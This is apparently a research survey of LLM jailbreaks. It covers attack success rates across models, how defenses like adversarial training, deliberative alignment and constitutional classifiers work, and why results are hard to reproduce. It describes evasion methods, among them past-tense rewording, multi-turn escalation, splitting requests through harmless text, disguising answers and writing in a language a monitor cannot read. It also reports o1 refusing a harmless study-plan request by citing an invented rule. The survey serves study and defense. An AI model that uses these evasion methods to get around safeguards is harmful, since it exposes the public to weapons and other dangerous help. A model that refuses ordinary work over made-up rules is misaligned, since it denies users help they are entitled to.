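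The jailbreak worked 93% of the time on o4-mini and 49% on GPT-5-mini. On gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two OpenAI models that anyone can download, it worked 97.2% of the time (243 out of 250). GPT-5, then ChatGPT's main model, refused all 20 times. The latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok also declined a series of questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

Twenty refusals in a row make a high failure rate unlikely but don't rule out a low one. A model that complied 10% of the time would still refuse every request in about one in eight sets of 20 tests. The GPT-5 result also doesn't cover all of ChatGPT, which moved free users from GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini after ten messages in five hours. A free user could therefore try the jailbreak in the morning and get a refusal, then get an answer after a long chat, without having chosen a different model.

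The percentages include answers whether or not their instructions would work. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about biological weapons for NBC News. Many individual steps looked correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work together.

### Attacks spread over several messages

Conley and Chang (2026), security researchers at the networking company Cisco, published a much larger test of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI in *Proprietary Problems*. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and about 466 multi-message attacks, in which the attacker could respond to a refusal by rephrasing, splitting up the task or escalating slowly.

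With single prompts, the attack success rate ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 65% for Amazon's Nova Micro. With several messages, it ranged from 8% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. A single-prompt technique that Cisco calls "soft paraphrase" is probably the closest to the simple rewordings in the earlier studies, and it succeeded 29% of the time across the 15 models. That figure doesn't measure the usual failure rate for reworded requests, because the researchers chose many of the prompts for being difficult to resist.

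Most models did worse when the attacker could keep talking. Here are some of the results:

| Model | Single prompts | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

A model's resistance to single prompts did not reliably predict its resistance in conversation. GPT-5.4 looked almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts, but it failed more than twice as often over several messages. All three Amazon models failed less often over several messages than on single prompts. The two parts of the test used different attack techniques, so this doesn't necessarily mean that longer conversations make the Amazon models safer.

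The Grok result is the clearest comparison in the table because only the reasoning setting changed. Turning reasoning on roughly halved the success rate over several messages. Someone who uses Grok through another company's app may not know which setting that company chose.

Model size didn't reliably predict failure rates either. GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, the smaller and cheaper versions of GPT-5.4, both failed about 12% of the time over several messages, half as often as the full model. But in the NBC News test, GPT-5-mini did much worse than the larger GPT-5. An earlier Cisco test of eight models with downloadable weights found failure rates from about 26% for a very small Google model to 93% for Mistral Large 2, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*.

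These numbers are easy to misread outside the original report. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* put the 88% in its headline, right after the words about bioweapons, but that was the rate for one model in one configuration, across many kinds of harmful request. The article also repeated a *Wall Street Journal* report that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. That shows such failures are possible, but not how often they happen.

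### Why these percentages don't make a ranking

The attack success rate was 88% for both GPT-4o in the past-tense study and Grok 4.1 Fast in Cisco's test, but the two studies measured it differently. The matching figures therefore don't mean that the models are equally easy to jailbreak. GPT-4o's figure is the share of requests that got an unsafe answer at least once in 20 separate tries. Grok's is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, in conversations where the attacker could adapt. The two studies also used different requests.

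| Test | What the result counts | Safeguards in place | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | Requests with at least one unsafe answer in 20 tries | The model, plus an input filter for the o1 models | GPT-4, with two others as a check |
| OpenAI | Average score on the most harmful tenth of results | The model, with some outside safeguards relaxed | Automated grader, with many errors reviewed by hand |
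| NBC News | Tests in which the model gave a harmful answer | Not stated | Not stated |
| Conley and Chang | Single prompts or multi-message attacks that succeeded | The model, without a product's filters or system prompt | Cisco's own labelling process |

Repeated attempts can by themselves turn a low success rate into a high one. Suppose a rewording has a 10% chance of working each time it is tried, whatever the request. A tester who tries each request once will report an attack success rate of about 10%, while one who allows 20 tries and counts any success will report about 88%. Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on the attacker. Someone trying to get a dangerous recipe from a chatbot needs only one success and can usually keep trying unless the developer suspends the account.

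The choice of attack matters just as much. OpenAI's roughly 20 variations mostly failed against o4-mini, while NBC News's single text nearly always worked. These results are compatible because a test with a fixed list of attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, and a model that resists all of them can still fail against another. Results also depend on the safeguards and the judge. Replacing GPT-4 with another judge lowered the measured success rate of past-tense rewording against GPT-4o from 88% to 65%.

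MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, has tried to provide a common measure. Its jailbreak benchmark first scores a system on plain harmful prompts, then applies publicly known jailbreaks and reports how far the score drops. This separates the effect of the jailbreak from the model's ordinary failures. But readers need the starting score as well as the drop, because a model that already answers many plain harmful requests has less room to get worse and can show a small drop while being very unsafe.

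### Do simple rewordings still work on the strongest models?

A fair comparison requires the same attacks on every model. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, ran such a comparison in the summer of 2026. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted the techniques instead of copying published prompts, because developers tend to block the exact wording of a jailbreak once it has spread. They built 1,500 jailbreaks from these techniques. A computer picked the techniques at random for 1,000 of them, and an experienced tester designed the other 500.

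The test used 360 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Trying every jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so each jailbreak was first tried on eight requests per type of threat. Those that worked on at least half were tried on a larger set, and those that passed that stage were tried on all 72 requests of that type. Timm and colleagues called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72. This definition is narrower than OpenAI's, since success on one type of threat was enough.

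| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 designed by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also had none. So on the most dangerous subjects, whether a ready-made jailbreak works now depends heavily on who made the model. Newer models aren't always better. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks for biological threats, down from the ten that the expert's set produced on Grok 4.3, but it had a similar or larger number for every other type of threat.

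FAR.AI also estimated the cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts it at $58 for Grok 4.5 and over $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. The estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

A model that scored zero in this test may still have complied with some harmful requests, because a jailbreak that worked on a quarter of them would normally have dropped out at the first stage. The automated judge was also strict. In a check against 600 replies that people had labelled, it wrongly counted 2.3% of the harmless replies as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes. If it missed that share throughout, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would have scored about 69% and fallen short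 of the threshold. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but they don't think the errors change the ranking of the models.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the model failed to refuse 41% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests. OpenAI's tests left out the production classifiers and used attacks built to beat GPT models. FAR.AI reached the model through OpenAI's public interface, where the company can add other safeguards, and used attacks that weren't designed for any particular model. Safeguards outside the model may therefore explain much of the gap, and Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defenses. GPT-6 Astra, which came out after FAR.AI's test, did much better than Sol in those OpenAI tests, so the model itself seems to have improved as well.

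A clever phrase alone usually no longer gets past the best-defended models on these subjects. FAR.AI left out methods that query a model repeatedly and adjust the attack after each reply. These can work where fixed jailbreaks fail, but each requires a long and expensive search. Amy Chang of Cisco told the *Wall Street Journal* that no model can be completely protected from a persistent enough user, The Next Web reported.

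However, FAR.AI chose requests with few innocent uses, the kind developers have worked hardest to block. A simple rewording can still get a model to answer ambiguous requests, like those in Uppaal and colleagues' tests.

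## Can broader training or added filters close the gap?

If a model answers harmful requests phrased in the past tense because its refusal training contained few such requests, developers can add more. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using the service that lets OpenAI's customers train its models further. They reworded 50 of their 100 harmful requests in the past tense, several times each, and paired all 394 rewordings with the same one-line refusal. They used the other 50 requests to test the model.

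To keep the model from refusing too often, they mixed the refusals with ordinary conversations in four proportions. They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about the same topics as the harmful ones.

| Share of refusals in the added training | Requests on which the past-tense rewording worked | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
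| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

When refusals made up 5% of the training mix, the rewording stopped working altogether, but the model refused 22 of the 100 harmless requests, up from 3. With 2%, it refused far fewer harmless requests, but the rewording still worked on about a quarter of the harmful ones. The harmless requests were borderline by design, so ordinary users would run into fewer refusals than the table shows. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve the trade-off, which seems likely given how small their training set was.

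The retraining closed one gap that the researchers already knew about, but such a fix can carry over poorly to other kinds of attack. Developers had trained R2D2, another model in the same study, specifically against computer-generated strings, yet the past-tense rewording worked on 98% of requests, the highest rate of any model in the main test. R2D2 was weak to begin with, since it also answered 23% of the plain requests. Developers also can't list every wording, because 20 languages, three tenses and 50 kinds of document make 3,000 versions of each request even without paraphrasing.

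Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tried to generate the missing wordings automatically. For each harmful behaviour, they gave a harmful answer to a type of language model that can fill in text before a passage as well as after it, and had it write 1,000 requests that might lead to that answer. They kept the 16 requests that worked best as jailbreaks and trained two open models to refuse them, even after small worst-case changes to the numbers that represent each word. To keep the models useful, they also penalized changes in how the models handled ordinary conversations. These models resisted attacks considerably better than models trained on a fixed list of requests.

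Hu and colleagues also proved a limit on how far this training can miss its target:

$$|R_{\text{all}} - R_{\text{gen}}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

Here $R_{\text{gen}}$ is the model's average worst-case error on the generated requests, $R_{\text{all}}$ is the same average over all requests people might write, and $M$ is the largest possible error. The term $\varepsilon$ measures how much the generated requests differ from real ones. If the generator imitates people well, $\varepsilon$ is small and good results in training will carry over to real use. But measuring $\varepsilon$ would require complete knowledge of how people phrase harmful requests, and the generator was needed because that knowledge is missing.

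### Teaching the model the rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes some jailbreaks and over-refusals to models having to infer a policy from labelled examples and then apply it without time to think. OpenAI's method, also called deliberative alignment, trains a reasoning model on the text of the policy itself.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. It puts the relevant part of the policy in the system prompt, has the model reason about a request and answer it, and then deletes the policy from the saved example. Training on many such examples teaches the model to recall the rules without being shown them. In a final stage, a second model that can see the policy scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. In OpenAI's main illustration, a user writes a request in a simple cipher. The o1 model decodes it in its reasoning,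 recognizes an attempt to get around the policy, and refuses.

OpenAI (2024) reported fewer errors of both kinds for o1 than for the older GPT-4o. On a set of difficult harmful requests, 92% of o1's answers were safe, compared with 71.3% of GPT-4o's. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, o1 gave a proper answer 94% of the time and GPT-4o 92.4%. The biggest change was on harmless requests that included images, where the rate of proper answers rose from 48% to 96%, but the rate of safe answers to harmful requests with images fell from 99% to 96%. The two models also differ in much more than their safety training, so the improvement can't all be attributed to deliberative alignment.

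Reasoning can lead a model to refuse requests because of rules it has invented. When one user asked o1 for help with a study plan for a university application, the model refused, citing in its reasoning a rule against helping applicants cheat. OpenAI says no such rule exists. OpenAI also checked about 102,000 simulated conversations with an early version of o1 and found that the model had withheld information because of an invented rule in 0.09% of them.

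In *On Deliberative Alignment*, which is otherwise positive about the method's effect on jailbreaks, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the test attacks were developed by people trying to beat models without it. Attackers will now target the reasoning. Past-tense rewording exploited that reasoning by accident. When it worked on the early o1 models, they often acknowledged in their reasoning that the request might be harmful, but then treated it as a question about history and answered. They had learned the policy but misjudged whether it applied.

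### Giving a safe partial answer

OpenAI's next method, the safe completions of Yuan and colleagues, makes that judgment less important because training scores the answer, not the user's apparent intent. Besides complying or flatly refusing, the model can give general information without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest something else. OpenAI had to rewrite its policy on crime to match, and replaced a test of whether the user seemed to want advice on wrongdoing with a test of whether the answer would make the harm materially easier to carry out.

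Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5, which had this training, gave safe answers more often than o3, which was trained to refuse. The difference was 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. A cleaner comparison used two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's more helpful 30% of the time.

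The remaining failures also became milder. Among unsafe answers to biological requests, 42.7% of o3's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers think the extra failures were mostly minor. Part of its gain in helpfulness comes from the scoring scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score. Still, on 620 biology prompts that included harmless questions made to look dangerous, it was more helpful and no less safe. The main test used prompts from everyday use of ChatGPT, so it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle someone who keeps attacking.

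Other researchers are also working on constructive safe answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes this body of work as growing, although its own method keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and safer alternatives.

### Putting classifiers around the model

A user can word a request for dangerous instructions in many ways, but an answer is dangerous only if it contains those instructions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that catching harmful answers may therefore be easier than anticipating every harmful question. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's filters, which check both questions and answers.

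The "constitution" is a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes example requests and answers for each item, and software then translates and paraphrases them and adds known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic trains one classifier on requests and another on answers. The answer classifier rescores the answer after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

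Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get answers to ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody extracted all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but a software error had let through up to 128 more tokens after its classifier flagged an answer. The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which made it useless as a product.

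Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version. In an automated test with jailbreaks about chemical weapons, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to under 5%. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and running the model took 23.7% more computing. The strict prototype's result came from a different test, in which people spent thousands of hours attacking it. The version with few false refusals faced a fixed set of computer-generated attacks.

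Further testing exposed weaknesses in the design. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a request through a longer harmless text, and others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless on its own. These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another. But Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) warn in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers can probably find versions that reduce the model's performance less.

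Their main fix was a classifier that reads each answer together with the request that led to it. It worked better but used more compute, so they added a first check that needs little compute, ran it on all traffic, and sent only suspicious conversations to the classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe that reads activations the model already computes. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier.

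| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million test queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A serious jailbreak here is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The drop in computation is large and hard to dispute. The drop in false refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 study, but the earlier design in their own table had a rate of only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

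The evidence on robustness is limited for the final version, at the bottom of the table. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 queries. At the earlier design's rate, they would have expected 3.7, but would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Paid testers also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but outside experts did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

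Even when the average rate of false refusals is low, some users can be affected more than others. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in false refusals on chemistry questions, and the classifier that Anthropic later added to Fable 5 affected programmers.

### When layers fail together

An attacker has to get past every layer, which is the main reason for having several. Suppose the detective publisher's chatbot has refusal training, a classifier that checks questions and another that checks answers. Tested separately, each misses 100 out of 1,000 attempts to learn an ending. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss the same attempt is

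$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

So one attempt in 1,000 gets through.

Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 attempts are in Welsh and that the publisher trained all three layers only on English. Each layer misses all 50 Welsh attempts and 50 of the 950 English ones. Tested separately, each still misses 100. But an attempt that gets past the first layer now has a 53% chance of getting past the second, and one that gets past both has a 95% chance of getting past the third:

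$$0.1 \times 0.53 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

About 50 attempts get through instead of one, even though each layer's individual score is unchanged. Someone who works out why will write only in Welsh, and none of the layers will stop those attempts.

Real layers can share weaknesses in this way. OpenAI's filter for the early o1 models blocked far fewer requests in the past tense than plain ones, so the rewording that got past the models also got past the filter more often. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes another way to evade a weaker monitoring model, by writing to a capable model in a language or code that the monitor can't read.

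Sharma and colleagues tested the layers together on a sample of prompts from their human testers. With refusal training alone, 14% of the attacks worked. Adding the classifier for requests cut this to 2%, and then adding the one for answers cut it to 0.5%. The second classifier therefore stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the first, which is a real gain whether or not their failures are independent. Refusal training did little here, since only 16% of the attacks worked without it. That rate was low probably because many testers had changed the question so much that even an unguarded model's answer would not have counted as harmful.

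Developers can combine filters that make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that two classifiers built from separate language models tended to miss the same jailbreaks, while the probe and a classifier agreed less often. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute.

### How much resistance is enough?

The argument for these defenses is that they make attacks take more time and skill. The UK institute, a government research body, compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological requests on the first system, but more than seven hours and a new technique on the second. The institute credits several added safeguards, including deliberative alignment and Constitutional Classifiers, and expects a novice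 would need far longer. Even a temporary delay gives governments and others time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes easy to obtain and common.

Partial resistance is also more effective when a task has many steps. The best attacker in Anthropic's prototype test got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step of a dangerous ten-step process, the chance of getting all the details is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues offer this kind of model only as an illustration. It assumes the steps are independent, and an attacker who can retry failed steps will do better.

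Testing has not established full resistance. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by the time of its report, which covered models released up to October 2025. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in summer 2026, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that the group deliberately held some attacks back and calls the result a floor rather than a certificate of safety.

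More capable models won't solve the problem by themselves. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK institute, attributes the gains to engineering effort. In the institute's data, models' scores on a standard test of ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. This is partly good news, because a careless developer can catch up. FAR.AI argues that a defense already exists for every weakness it found. But until other developers adopt those defenses, an attacker who fails on one company's model can try another's.

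An attack that takes seven hours of expert work will be too much for most people who are merely curious or angry, but not for a well-funded group. If the expert publishes the attack, others can repeat it in minutes until the developer blocks it. So the improvement is worth having, but how much it helps depends on who is attacking and how quickly the developer responds.

Protection also varies by subject. Davies says breaking a model takes five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Some requests in the institute's tests worked without a jailbreak. The strongest classifiers cover a few subjects, such as biological weapons, where a strict filter inconveniences relatively few honest people. An equally strict filter for questions about fraud would also block bank staff and people checking whether an email is a scam. Protection is even weaker for models with downloadable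 weights, because anyone who runs one can switch off the classifiers and cheaply remove the refusal training.

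## Why can a second tester fail to get the same result?

Better defenses have made many failures rarer, and a rare failure is hard to show to someone else. Suppose a reader finds a wording that gets the detective publisher's chatbot to name the murderer 5% of the time. The reader tries it 20 times and sees the name once. The publisher's engineer tries it three times on the same chatbot with the same settings, gets three refusals, and replies that the chatbot is working properly.

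### How many tries does it take?

The formula for repeated attempts, $1-(1-p)^k$, gives these results for the wording that works 5% of the time:

| Attempts | Chance of seeing the failure at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 59 | 95% |

If both test this wording, the chance that the reader sees the failure in 20 tries and the engineer misses it in three is $0.64 \times 0.86$, or about 55%.

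The same formula shows how much a run of refusals can rule out. Setting $(1-p)^n$, the chance of $n$ refusals in a row, equal to 0.05 and solving for a small $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 attempts without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.3% takes 1,000 attempts without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The exact formula is better for small samples, and by that formula the 20 refusals that NBC News got from GPT-5 rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

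A second tester can also fail because people tend to report only the attempts that worked. Suppose someone tries 100 different rewordings once each, and each has a 5% chance of working. About five will work, and the person posts those five. They are no better than the other 95, so a second tester who tries each of the five once has a 77% chance of getting only refusals.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights waver on the same request. Larsen sent each model 876 plain harmful requests, five times at each of four temperatures. Another model labeled the replies as refusals, partial answers or full answers. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one label across the 20 tries. Some of this wavering was between a refusal and a hedged, partial answer. When Larsen merged the partial answers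 with one of the other two labels, the average share of requests with more than one label fell from 25% to between 11% and 18%.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict from a single try matched the majority verdict from all 20 tries for 92.5% of the requests. Verdicts varied far more for requests for copyrighted text than for any other kind, and hardly varied for requests about self-harm. That fits the ambiguity argument, since people disagree about whether reproducing a song lyric is harmful.

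Larsen's data also show that many failures are easy to reproduce, at least on small models, which limits how often a developer can blame bad luck. In 454 cases, a model fully answered a request at least once in the 20 tries. In the typical such case, the expected wait for a full answer was only two tries. However, 20 tries will usually miss a failure that happens 1% of the time, so these figures leave out most of the rarest failures.

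### When every attempt has to work

Working at least once in ten tries is a much weaker result for a jailbreak than working all ten times. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of $k$ successes in a row is $p^k$. With $p = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, the chance of at least one success is 99.9% and the chance of ten in a row is 0.1%. A researcher could honestly publish either number about the same prompt.

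Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), three researchers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, tried the stricter count in *The Great Pretender*. They start from a common problem, in which an attack has a published success rate of 80% but a prompt it produces works in only five out of ten attempts. They ran four published automated attacks. One tries many random variants of a request, two have another model keep rewriting the prompt, and one escalates over several messages. They tested the attacks on five open models from Meta, Google and IBM, with 1 to 70 billion weights, and used two sizes of Meta's Llama Guard to judge the results.

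Under their measure, a prompt counts as a jailbreak only if the judge returns a verdict of "harmful" on all $k$ evaluations. When they raised $k$ from 1 to 10, the attack success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in every combination of attack, model and judge. The most successful attack's rate fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

The fall in the attack success rate came entirely from the judge. When the judge's temperature was 0, requiring ten harmful verdicts gave the same rate as requiring one. At temperature 1, requiring ten instead of one lowered one attack's rate from 86% to 32%. The result therefore mostly reflects how consistently a judge labels answers, and is little evidence of whether a model would give the same answer again. One comparison also used only ten prompts, so a single changed verdict moved the rate by ten percentage points.

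Another of their experiments addresses lucky prompts more directly. When the attack software kept only prompts that had succeeded ten times in a row, the share that later passed all ten evaluations rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. Someone who wants others to be able to confirm a jailbreak can likewise retry it several times before posting it.

The number and arrangement of a tester's attempts can change which attack looks stronger. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) varied both, and two attacks swapped ranks.

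### Chance at a temperature of zero

Even when two testers set the temperature to 0, which should make the reply the same every time, commercial services often return different replies, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Monteuuis and colleagues checked this by sending 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at that setting. Claude Haiku 4.5's replies matched exactly 98.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's only 58.5%.

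Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the lab's main explanation, that the load on the servers keeps changing. A service processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can slightly change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. If "Sorry" and "Sure" have nearly equal scores, such a small difference can decide which one opens the reply. Two testers can then get different answers because the service had more traffic during one test than the other.

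Such differences can change whether a model refuses. At a temperature of 0, between 5% and 12% of the requests in Larsen's study still got more than one label across five runs. The judge caused some of these changes, since for one model, at least 9 of the 81 requests that changed label had received five identical replies.

Exactly repeatable output is possible but slower to produce. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of SGLang, a program for running language models, that gives repeatable results and runs about 34% slower on average. This version also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random picks, so it can repeat even a reply generated at a higher temperature. A developer that ran its service this way and stored the seeds could replay a reported answer exactly, but an outsider using an ordinary chat app can't.

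### When the two testers aren't using the same thing

Unlike in the cases so far, the two testers may in practice have different models or different conditions, and no number of retries will make up for that difference.

Model versions with similar names can fail at very different rates. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) includes a simple attack that tries to persuade the model in a single message. It worked on 0.42% of attempts against Claude Fable 5 (about one in 240) and 7.63% against Fable 5.1 (about one in 13). Someone who reports a failure only "in Fable" leaves out the version, which is what a second tester most needs to know.

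Sometimes the model changes while its name stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that companies alter models for safety, to save money or to suit new hardware, often without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked at how often this happens by sending hourly requests to 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months and checking for sudden shifts in the probabilities of the first token. It found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the services. Two providers wouldn't give details when asked about this, though one of them said it makes changes regularly.

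Of those 37 changes, 34 affected models with downloadable weights, which a customer might expect to be the most stable. The method can't show whether a change affected refusals, but *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) cites earlier work that found measurable changes in the safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over several months.

#### The app and the programming interface

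Researchers usually test a model through its API, the interface that lets other software send it requests, while the public mostly uses the app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same questions through both the API and the app to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. On average, answers from the API were 3.4 percentage points more accurate, and they varied less from run to run. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4.

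The researchers' precautions show how much can differ between two people who think they are running the same test. They used the same subscription for all accounts on a given product and sent all requests from the same network. They switched off saved memory and chat history, opened a fresh browser for each run, and turned off tools such as web search where they could. They sent each question to the app and the API within seconds of each other, so that an update was unlikely to happen in between. They still couldn't rule out hidden experiments in which a company gives some users a different model.

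Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the app. They added the app's hidden system prompts, using copies that circulate online, and varied the sampling and reasoning settings. Some of these changes affected the answers, but none reliably made them match the app's. A developer's staff could get closer because they know the real system prompt. An outside tester who tries to confirm an app's failure through the API is partly guessing at how the app is set up.

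In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions from two safety and bias tests to ChatGPT's app and to the matching API model, three times each, with web search on and off. ChatGPT often refused a question in one setting and answered it in another. The three runs disagreed on up to 21% of the questions, depending on the setting. Web search lowered accuracy by up to 8 points and, on one of the tests, reversed whether the app or the API model did better.

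Neither the app nor the API is always safer. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots behave in conversations about delusions, the app version of ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often as the API version did. With ChatGPT-5, the gap was smaller, and the app behaved slightly worse.

#### Which model answers, and for whom

A product may also send a message to a different model, as Anthropic did with flagged requests to Fable 5 and ChatGPT did with free users after ten messages. Two testers may therefore name the same model in their reports when their answers came from different models.

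The account matters too, because developers set tighter or looser limits for some users. An account used to attack a model for a week may get more refusals than a new one would. The formula for repeated attempts may then be inaccurate, because it assumes that every try has the same chance of working.

Region could matter too, if a company offers different models or applies different rules in different countries. There is little evidence on this. Wang and colleagues kept the network constant and didn't measure its effect.

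Saved memory adds text that the user doesn't see in the current chat. If a reader once told the publisher's chatbot about working in a library, the chatbot may treat a later request for a catalogue entry as routine. The engineer sends the same request from a blank account and gets a refusal. Encarnación and colleagues cite earlier research that found differences between API answers and those from people's own logged-in accounts.

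Earlier messages in the same chat have a stronger claim to be part of the prompt, because the model computes each token from the whole conversation. The conversation also includes the model's own replies, and those vary. Suppose a failure depends on four earlier replies going a certain way, each with a 70% chance, and then on a final answer with a 50% chance. A second tester who sends the same five messages will see the failure

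$$0.7^4 \times 0.5 \approx 12\%$$

of the time. If the tester can load the original replies into the conversation as well, only the last step is left to chance and the figure is 50%. Many APIs allow this, but a chat app usually doesn't.

### An attack that stopped working

Developers also read about jailbreaks, and they often fix a failure before anyone else has tried to confirm it. The best-documented case is an attack from July 2023 that adds a computer-generated string to a harmful request. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) reported results for strings built on an open model called Vicuna and then tried on commercial models. About two months later, *SmoothLLM* (2023), which proposed a defense, repeated part of that test. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) used the attack as a baseline on later versions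 of the models.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| *SmoothLLM*, about two months later | 28.7% | 5.6% |
| *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, later versions | 57% | 4% |

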